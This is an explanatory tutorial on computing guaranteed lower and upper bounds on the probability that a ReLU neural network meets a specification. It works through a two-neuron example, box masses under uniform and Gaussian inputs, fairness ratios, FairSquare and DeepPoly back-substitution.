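# Guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a neural network meets a specification

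## What is being bounded, and why two kinds of region give two bounds

Probabilistic verification takes a trained neural network, a specification (a condition that the network's output should meet) and a probability distribution over inputs. It computes guaranteed bounds on the satisfaction probability p, which is the probability that the output meets the condition for an input drawn at random from that distribution. Computing p exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore compute a lower bound and an upper bound, and prove that p lies between them.

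### Networks, specifications and counterexamples

Much of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks, which pass a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. An affine layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned constants. The ReLU layer after it applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of these vectors is a neuron. The whole network is therefore a continuous function made of flat pieces. As long as the ReLU layers keep the same neurons and set the same ones to zero, the output changes linearly with the input.

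We write the specification as a score g(x) that is at least 0 exactly when the condition holds at input x. An input with g(x) < 0 is a counterexample, and p is the probability that g(x) ≥ 0.

A common specification is local robustness of a classifier, which *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) defines as producing the same label for an input x and for every input within a distance δ of x. An image classifier outputs one number per label and picks the label with the largest number, so g can be the number for the correct label minus the largest of the others. A counterexample would be a slightly altered photograph of a car that the network labels as something else. The distribution might be uniform or Gaussian noise on the pixels.

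A conventional verifier answers this kind of question with yes or no, by either proving that no counterexample exists or finding one. A counterexample shows that the network can violate the requirement, but not how often. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose two inputs range over [0,1] and whose output should never be negative. The verifier finds that the input (1, 0) gives −5, so the network fails. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 input points (87.7%) violate the requirement. A network that failed at only one grid point would have received the same verdict, so the verdicts can't be used to choose the safer network. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) treats the yes-or-no question as a special case of the quantitative one, asking only whether the probability is 1.

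The special case is the right one to study when an attacker chooses the input. A counterexample of tiny probability may then be as dangerous as a common one, so p is a poor measure of risk. Most robustness research still takes this worst-case view, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field. The probabilistic version in *Robustness of Neural Networks* is meant for settings without an attacker, where inputs come from a real-world distribution and only the likely ones matter.

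### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs x1 and x2, drawn uniformly from the square [−1,1] × [−1,1], and a network with two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g = 1 − h1 − h2.

The specification holds when h1 + h2 is at most 1. At the input (0.2, 0.3), the sums are 0.5 and −0.1, so h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and g = 0.5. At (0.75, 0), both neurons equal 0.75 and g = −0.5, so this input is a counterexample.

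We can find p exactly by dividing the square into three vertical strips. Where x1 ≤ 0, the sum of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is 2·x1 ≤ 0, so at most one of them is positive. Neither exceeds 1, so h1 + h2 ≤ 1 and the specification holds throughout the left half. Where x1 > 0.5, every input is a counterexample, because ReLU(z) ≥ z and therefore h1 + h2 ≥ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 > 1.

In the strip between, where 0 < x1 ≤ 0.5, the specification holds wherever both neurons are active, because their sum is 2·x1 ≤ 1. It fails only where one neuron is active and its output exceeds 1, which happens when x1 + |x2| > 1. These points form two right triangles, one at the top of the strip and one at the bottom, each with legs of length 0.5 and area 0.125.

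| Part of the square | Area | Area of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 < x1 ≤ 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x1 > 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole square | 4 | 1.25 |

Since the distribution is uniform, probability is area divided by 4. The satisfaction probability is p = (4 − 1.25)/4 = 11/16 = 0.6875.

### Safe regions, counterexample regions and the gap

Nobody can draw such a picture for a network with thousands of neurons, but we can often prove something about part of the input space. Two kinds of proof are useful.

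Let F be the set of all inputs with g(x) ≥ 0, and let P(A) stand for the mass of a region A, the probability that a random input falls in it. Then p = P(F). Suppose someone has proved that every input in a region S satisfies the specification. S lies inside F, and a set never has more mass than a set that contains it, so P(S) ≤ p. Suppose also that a second region V provably contains only counterexamples. V lies outside F, and everything outside F has mass 1 − p. So P(V) ≤ 1 − p, and therefore p ≤ 1 − P(V). Together:

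P(S) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(V).

No input belongs to both S and V, so the upper bound minus the lower bound, 1 − P(V) − P(S), equals the probability that an input lies in neither. This difference, called the gap, measures how much of the distribution remains undecided.

In the worked example, S can be the left half of the square, with mass 0.5, and V can be the strip x1 > 0.5, with mass 0.25. The bounds are then 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 0.75, and the gap of 0.25 is the mass of the middle strip. Within that strip, the box where |x2| ≤ 0.5 is also safe, because x1 + |x2| cannot exceed 1 there. Adding the box's mass of 0.125 to the lower bound raises it to 0.625, while the upper bound stays at 0.75.

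Two small squares remain, and the line between satisfaction and violation divides each diagonally into two triangles. No finite number of boxes fills a triangle exactly, so a method that uses only boxes can make the gap in this example arbitrarily small but never zero.

The argument does not require g to be a neural network, or S and V to be boxes, but boxes are popular because their mass is easy to compute. In practice, S is a collection of safe boxes and V a collection of counterexample boxes, and the mass of each collection is found by adding up the masses of its boxes. This sum is correct only if the boxes do not overlap, except at shared borders of zero mass. In the example, counting the left half twice would give a "lower bound" of 1, above the true probability of 0.6875. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues,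 2026) states the two-sided bound in this form, for boxes under a Gaussian distribution. The paper describes the masses of the boxes as independent, but the sum requires the boxes to be disjoint, which its subdivision method ensures.

The two regions need different proofs, and the second is easy to get wrong. Every input in V must be a counterexample, so a region that merely contains one does not qualify. Under a continuous distribution, any finite set of points has probability zero, so finding individual counterexamples, however many, leaves the upper bound at 1.

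A counterexample does carry some information. Because g is continuous, an input with g(x) < 0 has a neighbourhood in which g stays negative, and if the distribution gives that neighbourhood positive mass, p must be below 1. But by how much? That takes a proof about a region of definite size. Around the counterexample (0.75, 0), consider the box with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, borders excluded. Both neurons are active throughout, so g = 1 − 2·x1, which is negative. The box has area 0.25 and mass 1/16, and the upper bound drops from 1 to 15/16. The point by itself contributed nothing to that figure except a good place to look. (Under a discrete distribution matters are different, because individual inputs then have mass of their own.)

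### Sound bounds and confident ones

A bound is sound if it is certain to be true. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, similarly call a verifier that gives a verdict sound if p reaches the required threshold whenever the verifier declares that it does. They call a sound verifier complete if it makes this declaration whenever p reaches the threshold. The bounds 0 and 1 on p are sound for every network, so the difficulty is in making sound bounds tight.

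The bounds are sound because the analysis classifies a region only when it is certain of the result. For each region, it computes two numbers guaranteed to enclose the values of g. If the smaller is at least 0, the region is safe. If the larger is below 0, the region contains only counterexamples. Otherwise the region stays undecided and counts toward neither sum, so loose enclosures make the bounds on p less tight but still correct. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, prove that when the enclosures of g are valid, the bounds on p are valid after every step of the computation, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. This guarantee applies only to the chosen input distribution. If real inputs follow a different one, the bounds may not hold for the probability that the network meets the specification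 on those inputs.

A claim that is "true with 99.9% confidence" differs from a guaranteed one because it comes from a procedure that draws random samples and may return a false statement in up to one run in a thousand. The output doesn't indicate when this has happened. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" and prefer certainty for uses such as medicine or autonomous driving.

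The difference also matters within the two-sided argument. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that estimates each neuron's range from sampled inputs, using a classical result on tolerance limits. Suppose a share 1 − R of all inputs gives values below a certain level. The chance that n independent samples all miss that share is R to the power n. Keeping this chance at or below 1 − ψ, where ψ is the desired confidence, requires n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) samples. With R and ψ both set to 0.999, 6,905 samples are enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs give values below the smallest one sampled. The sample may still be unlucky, and even if it isn't, some inputs may give values outside the estimated range. A box judged safe on this evidence might therefore contain counterexamples,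 and a lower bound that included its full mass would no longer be sound.

Sampling, however, treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated violation probabilities with a Monte Carlo technique for rare events, and reported that it scaled to larger networks than formal verification could handle. Any violation their method finds is certain, but if it finds none, the user has only a statistical estimate.

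### Split-and-bound and FairSquare

People computed bounds this way for other systems before applying the method to neural networks. Yeh (1988), in *Predicting the Likely Behaviors of Continuous Nonlinear Systems in Equilibrium*, introduced a method called SAB, for "split and bound". It divides the input space into boxes, bounds the system's behaviour in each, and marks the boxes in which a criterion always holds or always fails. The total probability of the boxes where the criterion always holds is a lower bound on the probability that it is met, and one minus the total probability of the boxes where it always fails is an upper bound.

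Yeh's example was a patient's pulmonary vascular resistance, which is the difference between two blood pressures divided by the cardiac output. Values above 1.62 are a bad sign in critically ill surgical patients. Yeh modelled the three uncertain inputs with a joint Gaussian distribution. In one of the boxes, the first pressure was at most 25.47, the second at least 15.95 and the output at least 6.41. The resistance there cannot exceed (25.47 − 15.95)/6.41, about 1.49, so the method marked the box as passing. When Yeh stopped the program, the passing boxes had a total probability of at least 0.438 and the failing ones at least 0.042. The probability of a dangerous value therefore lay between about 4% and 57%. A simulation with 1,000 samples had suggested 20%. The interval was wide, but it was enough to decide to monitor the patient, because a risk of at least 4% justified doing so.

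SAB also allowed for uncertainty in the input distribution, which many later methods assume is known. Yeh required only a lower bound on the probability density. This leaves a gap between the two bounds on p that splitting cannot remove. If the density bound accounts for 70% of the probability, the gap is always at least 0.3.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) applies the same approach to decision-making programs, including small neural networks, with a tool called FairSquare. In the paper's running example, one program hires applicants based on college rank and years of experience. A second program describes the population, in which members of a protected group tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. FairSquare checks whether the group's hiring rate is more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else.

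FairSquare translates both programs into one logical formula that is true for exactly the random draws that lead to the event of interest, such as hiring an applicant from outside the group. It then modifies the formula so that the unknowns are the corners of a box and every point in the box must satisfy the original formula. It gives this modified formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Any solution is a safe box. FairSquare multiplies the probabilities of the box's intervals to get its mass, adds the mass to the lower bound, rules out any box that overlaps this one, and calls the solver again. Running the same procedure on the negated formula produces boxes in which the event never occurs, and these give the upper bound.

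With bounds on each probability, FairSquare can also bound the ratio of the two hiring rates, and so can prove a program fair or unfair without computing the exact ratio. In the example, the upper bound on the ratio fell below 0.9, which proved the program unfair. After the researchers changed the program to give experience five times the weight, the lower bound rose above 0.9, which proved the new version fair.

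As described so far, the solver could keep returning single points, which are correct solutions but have zero mass, so the bounds would never improve. Albarghouthi and colleagues prevented this by approximating each density with a step function and requiring the solver to find boxes with large mass under that approximation. The step functions affect only the choice of the next box. The sum uses each box's true mass, so a bad approximation slows the method down but doesn't make it unsound. In an earlier paper, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), the same group pointed out that the boxes can serve as a certificate, because an outsider can recompute their masses and check that each box lies inside the intended region.

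*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) compares FairSquare with VeriFair, which uses sampling, and acknowledges that FairSquare has the stronger guarantee because it never gives a wrong answer. VeriFair has a parameter for the permitted chance of a wrong answer, and FairSquare corresponds to setting it to zero. The paper adds that this chance was set so low that it had essentially no effect on VeriFair's outputs. That is a reasonable argument for someone checking the fairness of a single program, but it is weaker where a wrong answer could be catastrophic or an outsider wants a proof to check.

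FairSquare's weakness is its general-purpose solver, which needs a lot of computation and has to reason about every point of a box at once. Boetius and colleagues keep the disjoint boxes and the two running sums, but evaluate each box with techniques that need less computation and propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. DeepPoly is one such technique, and it encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input.

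## Stating the problem: the score, the input distribution and the mass of a box

A verifier needs the trained network, a score g whose sign shows whether the specification holds, and an input distribution under which it can compute the mass of a box.

### Writing a specification as one score

The simplest specifications compare two outputs. A network that decides on loan applications might output one number for "yes" and one for "no" and give the answer with the larger number. The specification "the network approves the application" then has the score g = y_yes − y_no.

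Any linear condition on the outputs works the same way. Wang and Tsiotras fold such a condition into the network's last affine layer, which leaves a network with a single output. In the worked example, the condition h1 + h2 ≤ 1 gives g = 1 − h1 − h2.

When several conditions must all hold, g is the minimum of their scores, because a minimum is at least 0 exactly when every entry is. The robustness score is an example, because the margin over the strongest other label is the smallest of all the margins. When any one of several conditions is enough, g is the maximum. Li and colleagues test a rocket-landing controller that, in certain tilted states, must set either the main engine's angle φ or the side thrust F below zero. The score is max(−φ, −F). (It also accepts values of exactly 0, which matters only if such values have positive probability.)

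The score remains a ReLU network when it includes minima and maxima, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The same bounding techniques therefore apply to it.

If the score does not match the intended property, the bounds will be valid for a different property. ACAS Xu, a common test case, is a set of 45 networks that advise crewless aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network outputs five numbers, y1 for "clear of conflict" and y2 to y5 for different turns, and advises the action with the lowest number. One standard property requires that, for certain inputs, "clear of conflict" never has the highest number, which would make it the worst-rated action. Its score is max(y2, …, y5) − y1, which is non-negative when the property holds. Boetius and colleagues print the formula with y1 included in the maximum. That score could never be negative, so every network would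 pass with probability 1. Li and colleagues describe the same property as violated when y1 is the lowest number, which is a different event.

### The mass of a box

The mass of a region is the integral of the probability density over it, and for most shapes this is hard to compute. As Albarghouthi and colleagues point out, even finding the volume of a convex polytope, a region with flat faces, is #P-hard. A box is much easier. If the inputs are independent, the integral splits into one factor per input:

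P(box) = [F1(b1) − F1(a1)] × … × [Fn(bn) − Fn(an)].

Here input i ranges from ai to bi, and Fi(t) is the probability that it is at most t.

For a uniform distribution, each factor is the length of the interval divided by the length of the whole range, so the mass is a ratio of volumes, as in the worked example.

For a Gaussian input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the factor is

½ [erf((b − μ)/(σ√2)) − erf((a − μ)/(σ√2))],

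where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1 and comes with any numerical library.

Suppose the two inputs of the worked example are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Take the safe box with x1 between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Since 0.5/(0.5·√2) ≈ 0.7071 and erf(0.7071) ≈ 0.6827, the factors are:

- for x1, ½ (0.6827 − 0) = 0.3413
- for x2, ½ (0.6827 + 0.6827) = 0.6827

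The mass is 0.3413 × 0.6827 ≈ 0.233, almost twice the uniform value of 0.125, because this Gaussian concentrates inputs near the centre.

The proof that the box is safe depends only on the network, so it holds under either distribution. The same is true of the proofs for the left half of the square and the region x1 > 0.5. The earlier proof for x1 > 0.5 works for every x2, so it also covers inputs outside the square. We can therefore reuse all three proofs and change only the masses, setting erf to 1 or −1 where a box extends to infinity.

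| Region | Proved to contain | Uniform mass | Gaussian mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | only safe inputs | 0.5 | 0.477 |
| 0 < x1 ≤ 0.5, −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 | only safe inputs | 0.125 | 0.233 |
| x1 > 0.5 | only counterexamples | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| Resulting bounds on p | | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.710 to 0.841 |

The mass is harder to compute for shapes other than boxes. Wang and Tsiotras split the problem by whether chosen neurons are active, which produces polytopes. With Gaussian inputs, the mass becomes the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables are all at most 0, which generally has no closed form. For other distributions, they suggest numerical integration or Monte Carlo sampling. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) applies Volesti, a sampling-based polytope integrator, to FairSquare's hiring example to estimate the fairness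 ratio. Volesti offers no direct statistical guarantee on its relative error, so a bound that relied on it would not be sound.

### Correlated, unbounded and discrete inputs

The method of Boetius and colleagues needs a closed form for the mass of every box. This allows independent inputs and also mixtures, where the mass is a weighted average of the masses under each component. Many other input distributions require some preparation.

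**Correlated Gaussians.** When Gaussian inputs are correlated, the mass of a box has no closed form. Boetius and colleagues therefore add a layer in front of the network that turns independent Gaussians into correlated ones, and work with boxes of the independent inputs. Suppose the original inputs z have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let x be a vector of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ, then Ax + μ has the same distribution as z, so the added layer computes Ax + μ. For two inputs with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.6, this layer computes z1 = x1 and z2 = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2. Each box of x then corresponds to a parallelogram in the original inputs.

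**Unbounded inputs.** A Gaussian input has no largest or smallest value. One option is to analyse only a bounded set that holds nearly all the mass. Li and colleagues suggest more than 99.999%. The bounds stay sound if everything outside the set counts as undecided, but the gap between them can never be smaller than the mass outside the set. In the Gaussian version of the example, the original square would be a poor choice, because 8.9% of inputs fall outside it. Boetius and colleagues instead start with an unbounded box and cut it at 0, then cut the positive side at 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the negative side at −1, −2, −4 and so on. The outermost pieces soon have almost no mass. In the example, x1 exceeds 1 with probability 2.3% and exceeds 2 with probability 0.003%.

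For an integer input, such as weekly working hours, the mass of an interval is the sum of the probabilities of the integers in it. A cut must put each integer on only one side. For example, 1 to 99 can be split into 1 to 50 and 51 to 99. If both parts contained 50, its mass, which is usually positive, would be counted twice. Continuous boxes can share a border because the border has zero mass.

**Categories.** Networks usually receive a category, such as a type of employer, in one-hot form, with one input per category that is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. A cut on one of these inputs separates the people in that category from everyone else, and the mass of a box is the total probability of the categories it still allows. The box may also contain impossible points, such as half of one category and half of another. These points can loosen the bounds on g but can't invalidate them.

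**Bayesian networks.** Attributes of real people depend on one another. A Bayesian network models this by giving each variable a distribution that depends on the values of a few others, so the mass of a box is a sum over those values. In the hiring example of Albarghouthi and colleagues, 15.9% of applicants belong to the protected group. College rank (lower is better) is normally distributed within and outside the group, with a standard deviation of 10 and means of 30 and 25 respectively. The probability of a rank of 5 or better is therefore 0.159 × 0.0062 + 0.841 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.020.

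Boetius and colleagues fitted a larger Bayesian network to US census data on about 100,000 people. For example, they estimated the distribution of education for each combination of sex and race by counting the education levels among people with that combination. A layer in front of the neural network can enforce rules that link inputs. The layer replaces education with min(education, age) so that nobody has more years of education than of age.

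**Polytopes.** Sometimes linear inequalities define which inputs are possible, so the input set is a polytope. Boetius and colleagues enclose it in a box and use the definition of conditional probability:

P(g ≥ 0 | x in polytope) = P(g ≥ 0 and x in polytope) / P(x in polytope).

The score for the numerator is the minimum of g and the scores of the inequalities. The denominator must be positive, and the same bounding method can prove that it is. Suppose the worked example, with its uniform distribution, allowed only inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 1. This removes a corner triangle of area 0.5, so the denominator is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Every input that meets the specification also meets the inequality, so the numerator is still 0.6875. The conditional probability is 0.6875/0.875 ≈ 0.786.

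All of these fixes require the user to know the distribution exactly. With a probability box, the user specifies only a lower and an upper limit on each cumulative distribution function Fi. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes an earlier method that derives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks from such inputs, but notes that these bounds are conservative.

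### Specifications that combine several probabilities

Some specifications compare probabilities with each other. Demographic parity requires a network's approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least a fraction γ of its rate for the advantaged group, and a common choice for γ is 0.8. Each rate is a conditional probability, which is a ratio of two ordinary ones, so Boetius and colleagues write the condition with four probabilities:

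(p1/p2) / (p3/p4) = p1·p4 / (p2·p3) ≥ γ.

Let m be the margin y_yes − y_no, and let a be the one-hot input that is 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else.

| Probability | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | disadvantaged and approved | min(m, −a) |
| p2 | disadvantaged | −a |
| p3 | advantaged and approved | min(m, a − 1) |
| p4 | advantaged | a − 1 |

Only p1 and p3 involve the network, and the other two follow from the input distribution. A variant of the specification applies only to qualified people. If being qualified means being at least 18, the minimum in all four rows also includes the score age − 18.

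The verifier computes bounds on each probability and combines them by interval arithmetic, which finds a range for a formula from the ranges of its parts. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. The reciprocal of an interval from l to u, with l positive, runs from 1/u to 1/l. Since probabilities are never negative, a lower bound ℓi and an upper bound ui on each pi give

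ℓ1·ℓ4 / (u2·u3) ≤ ratio ≤ u1·u4 / (ℓ2·ℓ3).

While ℓ3 is 0, the ratio has no finite upper bound, so the verifier cannot prove the network unfair until it finds a region of advantaged people whom the network approves.

Suppose 40% of people are disadvantaged, so p2 = 0.4 and p4 = 0.6, and the verifier has shown that p1 lies between 0.10 and 0.14 and p3 between 0.20 and 0.26. The ratio is at least 0.10 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.26) ≈ 0.58 and at most 0.14 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.20) = 1.05. With γ = 0.8, the network could still be fair or unfair. If further splitting narrows p1 to between 0.115 and 0.12 and p3 to between 0.235 and 0.24, the ratio lies between 0.72 and 0.77, and the network is certainly unfair. Interval arithmetic treats the probabilities as if they could vary independently, so the range may be wider than necessary, but it always contains the true ratio.

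### When to stop

A user who wants the value of p can stop when the gap between the bounds falls below a target. Boetius and colleagues used a target of 0.1 percentage points for 125 probabilities for an ACAS Xu network, and obtained bounds such as 91.7% and 91.8%.

If the requirement is that p be at least some threshold η, the computation can often stop much earlier. A lower bound of η or more proves that the network meets the requirement, and an upper bound below η proves that it doesn't. Wang and Tsiotras state the problem in this form. In the worked example with uniform inputs, the lower bound of 0.625 already proves that p is at least 0.6.

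The closer p is to the threshold, the more work it takes to reach a verdict. The true value in the example is 0.6875, so a threshold of 0.7 requires the upper bound to fall by more than 0.05. The counterexamples in the undecided region have a total mass of only 0.0625, and the verifier would have to find over 80% of it. With a threshold of exactly 0.6875, a method that uses only boxes would never finish, because its lower bound approaches p without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues exclude such ties when they prove that their method always reaches a verdict, and suggest avoiding them by making the requirement slightly stricter.

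The algorithm of Li and colleagues stops when the total undecided mass is below a target ε, but in their experiments they used a weaker rule and stopped when no single undecided region had a mass above ε. The bounds are still sound under this rule, but the gap between them can be much larger than ε because the masses of thousands of tiny regions add up. On nine ACAS Xu networks, where they ignored regions with a mass below 0.00001, the remaining gap was between 0.015 and 0.076.

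## Proving with DeepPoly that a box is all safe or all counterexamples

A box counts toward either bound on p only after a proof that its inputs are all safe or all counterexamples. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which supplies such proofs. Given a network and a box, DeepPoly computes one linear function that lies below g everywhere in the box and another that lies above g. Within the box, g therefore stays between the lowest value of the first function and the highest value of the second.

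### What plain intervals miss

The simplest way to bound g is to apply interval arithmetic to the network layer by layer. In the worked example, the two ReLU neurons have inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Over the square, both inputs range from −2 to 2, so h1 and h2 range from 0 to 2. Since g = 1 − h1 − h2, interval arithmetic puts g between −3 and 1.

The true minimum is −1. For g to reach −3, both neurons would have to equal 2 at the same input, but z1 = 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 = 0. Interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs.

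DeepPoly tracks this dependence. For each neuron, it stores an interval and two linear functions of earlier neurons that bound the neuron's value from below and above. Affine layers are already linear, so there both functions equal the neuron's value exactly, and only the ReLU layers need an approximation.

### Two lines for each ReLU neuron

Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u for every input in the box. There are three cases:

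- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the box and its output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout and its output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph bends at 0, so no single linear function matches it.

For an unstable neuron, the upper line is

u(z − l)/(u − l).

This line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line.

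The two natural candidates for the lower line are 0 and z, and both are valid because ReLU(z) is the larger of the two. DeepPoly chooses the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. This area is u(u − l)/2 with the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with the line z, so DeepPoly chooses 0 when u ≤ −l and z otherwise. For example, if z ranges from −0.5 to 2, the upper line is 0.8z + 0.4 and the lower line is z.

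Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but the number of combinations grows too quickly. A sum of 20 unstable neurons would have 2²⁰ possible lower bounds, more than a million. Singh, Gehr and colleagues therefore allow each neuron only one lower and one upper line.

### Substituting back to the inputs

To bound g, DeepPoly starts from the formula for g and replaces each neuron with one of its linear bounds, working backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. This is called back-substitution.

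On the whole square, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The upper line is z/2 + 1, and the two areas are equal, so the rule chooses 0 as the lower line. Both neurons have a minus sign in g, so a lower bound on g needs their upper lines:

g ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = −1 − (z1 + z2)/2 = −1 − x1.

The input x2 cancels out, which could not happen with plain intervals. Since x1 is at most 1, g is at least −2. The lower lines give the upper bound g ≤ 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so DeepPoly puts g between −2 and 1.

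To compute a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. For an upper bound, it does the reverse. Once only inputs remain, it computes the bound over a box by setting each input to the end of its interval that minimizes the expression for a lower bound, or maximizes it for an upper bound.

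In a deeper network, DeepPoly needs l and u for each ReLU neuron before it can choose that neuron's lines. It computes these bounds one layer at a time, treating each neuron as if it were the output. Singh, Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with a network that begins with the same two neurons as the worked example and has a second hidden layer. One neuron in that layer receives h1 + h2. Plain intervals give an upper bound of 4 for this sum, whereas back-substitution gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

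For a single neuron, the substitution takes time proportional to the number of layers times the square of the layer width. Singh, Laurel and colleagues point out that one can stop after a few layers and use the intervals stored there. The bounds become looser but stay sound.

A verifier should build the score g into the network and bound g directly, instead of bounding the outputs separately. For the two-output network in the DeepPoly paper, the analysis finds that the first output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference between −1 and 5.5, which does not prove that the first output is always larger. Back-substitution on the difference itself gives a range from 1 to 4, which does prove it. This range is tighter because the two outputs contain a common neuron, which cancels when the subtraction comes first. Even plain intervals would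 prove the claim if applied to the simplified difference.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues prove that every step preserves the inequalities, so the final bounds are sound. The formulas assume exact arithmetic, so the implementation allows for rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

### Classifying a box

Let L be the smallest value of the lower linear bound over a box, and U the largest value of the upper one. Since g stays between L and U on the box, the box is safe if L ≥ 0, contains only counterexamples if U < 0, and is undecided otherwise.

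Both bounds on p use the same DeepPoly analysis. The intervals and lines for the hidden neurons are the same in both directions, so only the last back-substitution has to run twice. U is much less useful in a conventional verifier, which can stop once it finds a single counterexample.

The table compares plain intervals with DeepPoly on five boxes from the worked example.

| Box | Plain intervals | DeepPoly | True range of g |
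|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −3 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | −1 to 1 | −1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | −3 to 1 | −1.4 to 0 | −1 to 0 |

**The left half.** Every input here satisfies the specification, but DeepPoly cannot prove it in one step. Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 2)/3 and

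g ≥ 1 − (z1 + z2 + 4)/3 = −(1 + 2·x1)/3.

At x1 = 0 this equals −1/3, although g is never below 0. At the input (0, 1), the error comes from the second neuron. There z2 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0, but its upper line gives 1/3.

The lines must be valid for every pair (z1, z2) with both values between −2 and 1, including (1, 1), which inputs in the left half can't produce because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 0. The pairs that can occur fill only 4/9 of the area the lines must cover. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error geometric loss. Their method reduces it by keeping the true shape of the set of pairs, but they developed it mainly for round input regions, where boxes fit especially badly.

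**The left-hand quadrants.** Cutting the left half at x2 = 0 solves the problem. In the upper quadrant, z2 ranges from −2 to 0, so the second neuron is inactive and contributes exactly 0. The first is unstable, with z1 between −1 and 1 and the upper line (z1 + 1)/2. Therefore

g ≥ 1 − (z1 + 1)/2 = (1 − x1 − x2)/2,

which is smallest at the corner (0, 1), where it equals 0. The quadrant is safe. The lower quadrant is its mirror image, with the two neurons exchanged, and is safe as well. Plain intervals also prove both quadrants safe, so here the cut matters more than the choice of method.

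In a box on the right, x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.5, so z1 ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and z2 from 0 to 1. Both neurons are active throughout the box, so DeepPoly is exact and gives g = 1 − z1 − z2 = 1 − 2·x1. Plain interval arithmetic does not account for x2 cancelling, so it leaves the box undecided.

The largest value of g in this box is 0, on the edge x1 = 0.5, where the specification just holds. Applied strictly, the test would therefore leave the box undecided. Subtracting the mass of the whole box is still correct, because the linear bound is negative everywhere else in the box and an edge has zero mass under a continuous distribution.

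The same reasoning works whenever U = 0 and the upper linear bound is not constant over the box, because a non-constant linear function can reach its maximum only on the border. If the bound is constantly 0, nothing follows, since g might be 0 throughout the box and the specification would then hold everywhere in it. Plain intervals give only the number 0, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Under a discrete distribution the border may have positive mass, so the strict test is the right one in that case.

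Over the whole right-hand strip, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 takes any value in the square, both neurons are unstable, with z between −0.5 and 2. Since 2 is larger than 0.5, the rule gives z as the lower line, and g ≤ 1 − z1 − z2 = 1 − 2·x1. This bound is negative for x1 > 0.5, so one analysis proves that every point in the strip to the right of its left edge is a counterexample. The argument is the same as in the earlier proof by hand, which also used ReLU(z) ≥ z. With 0 as the lower line, the upper bound would have been 1 and the strip would have stayed undecided.

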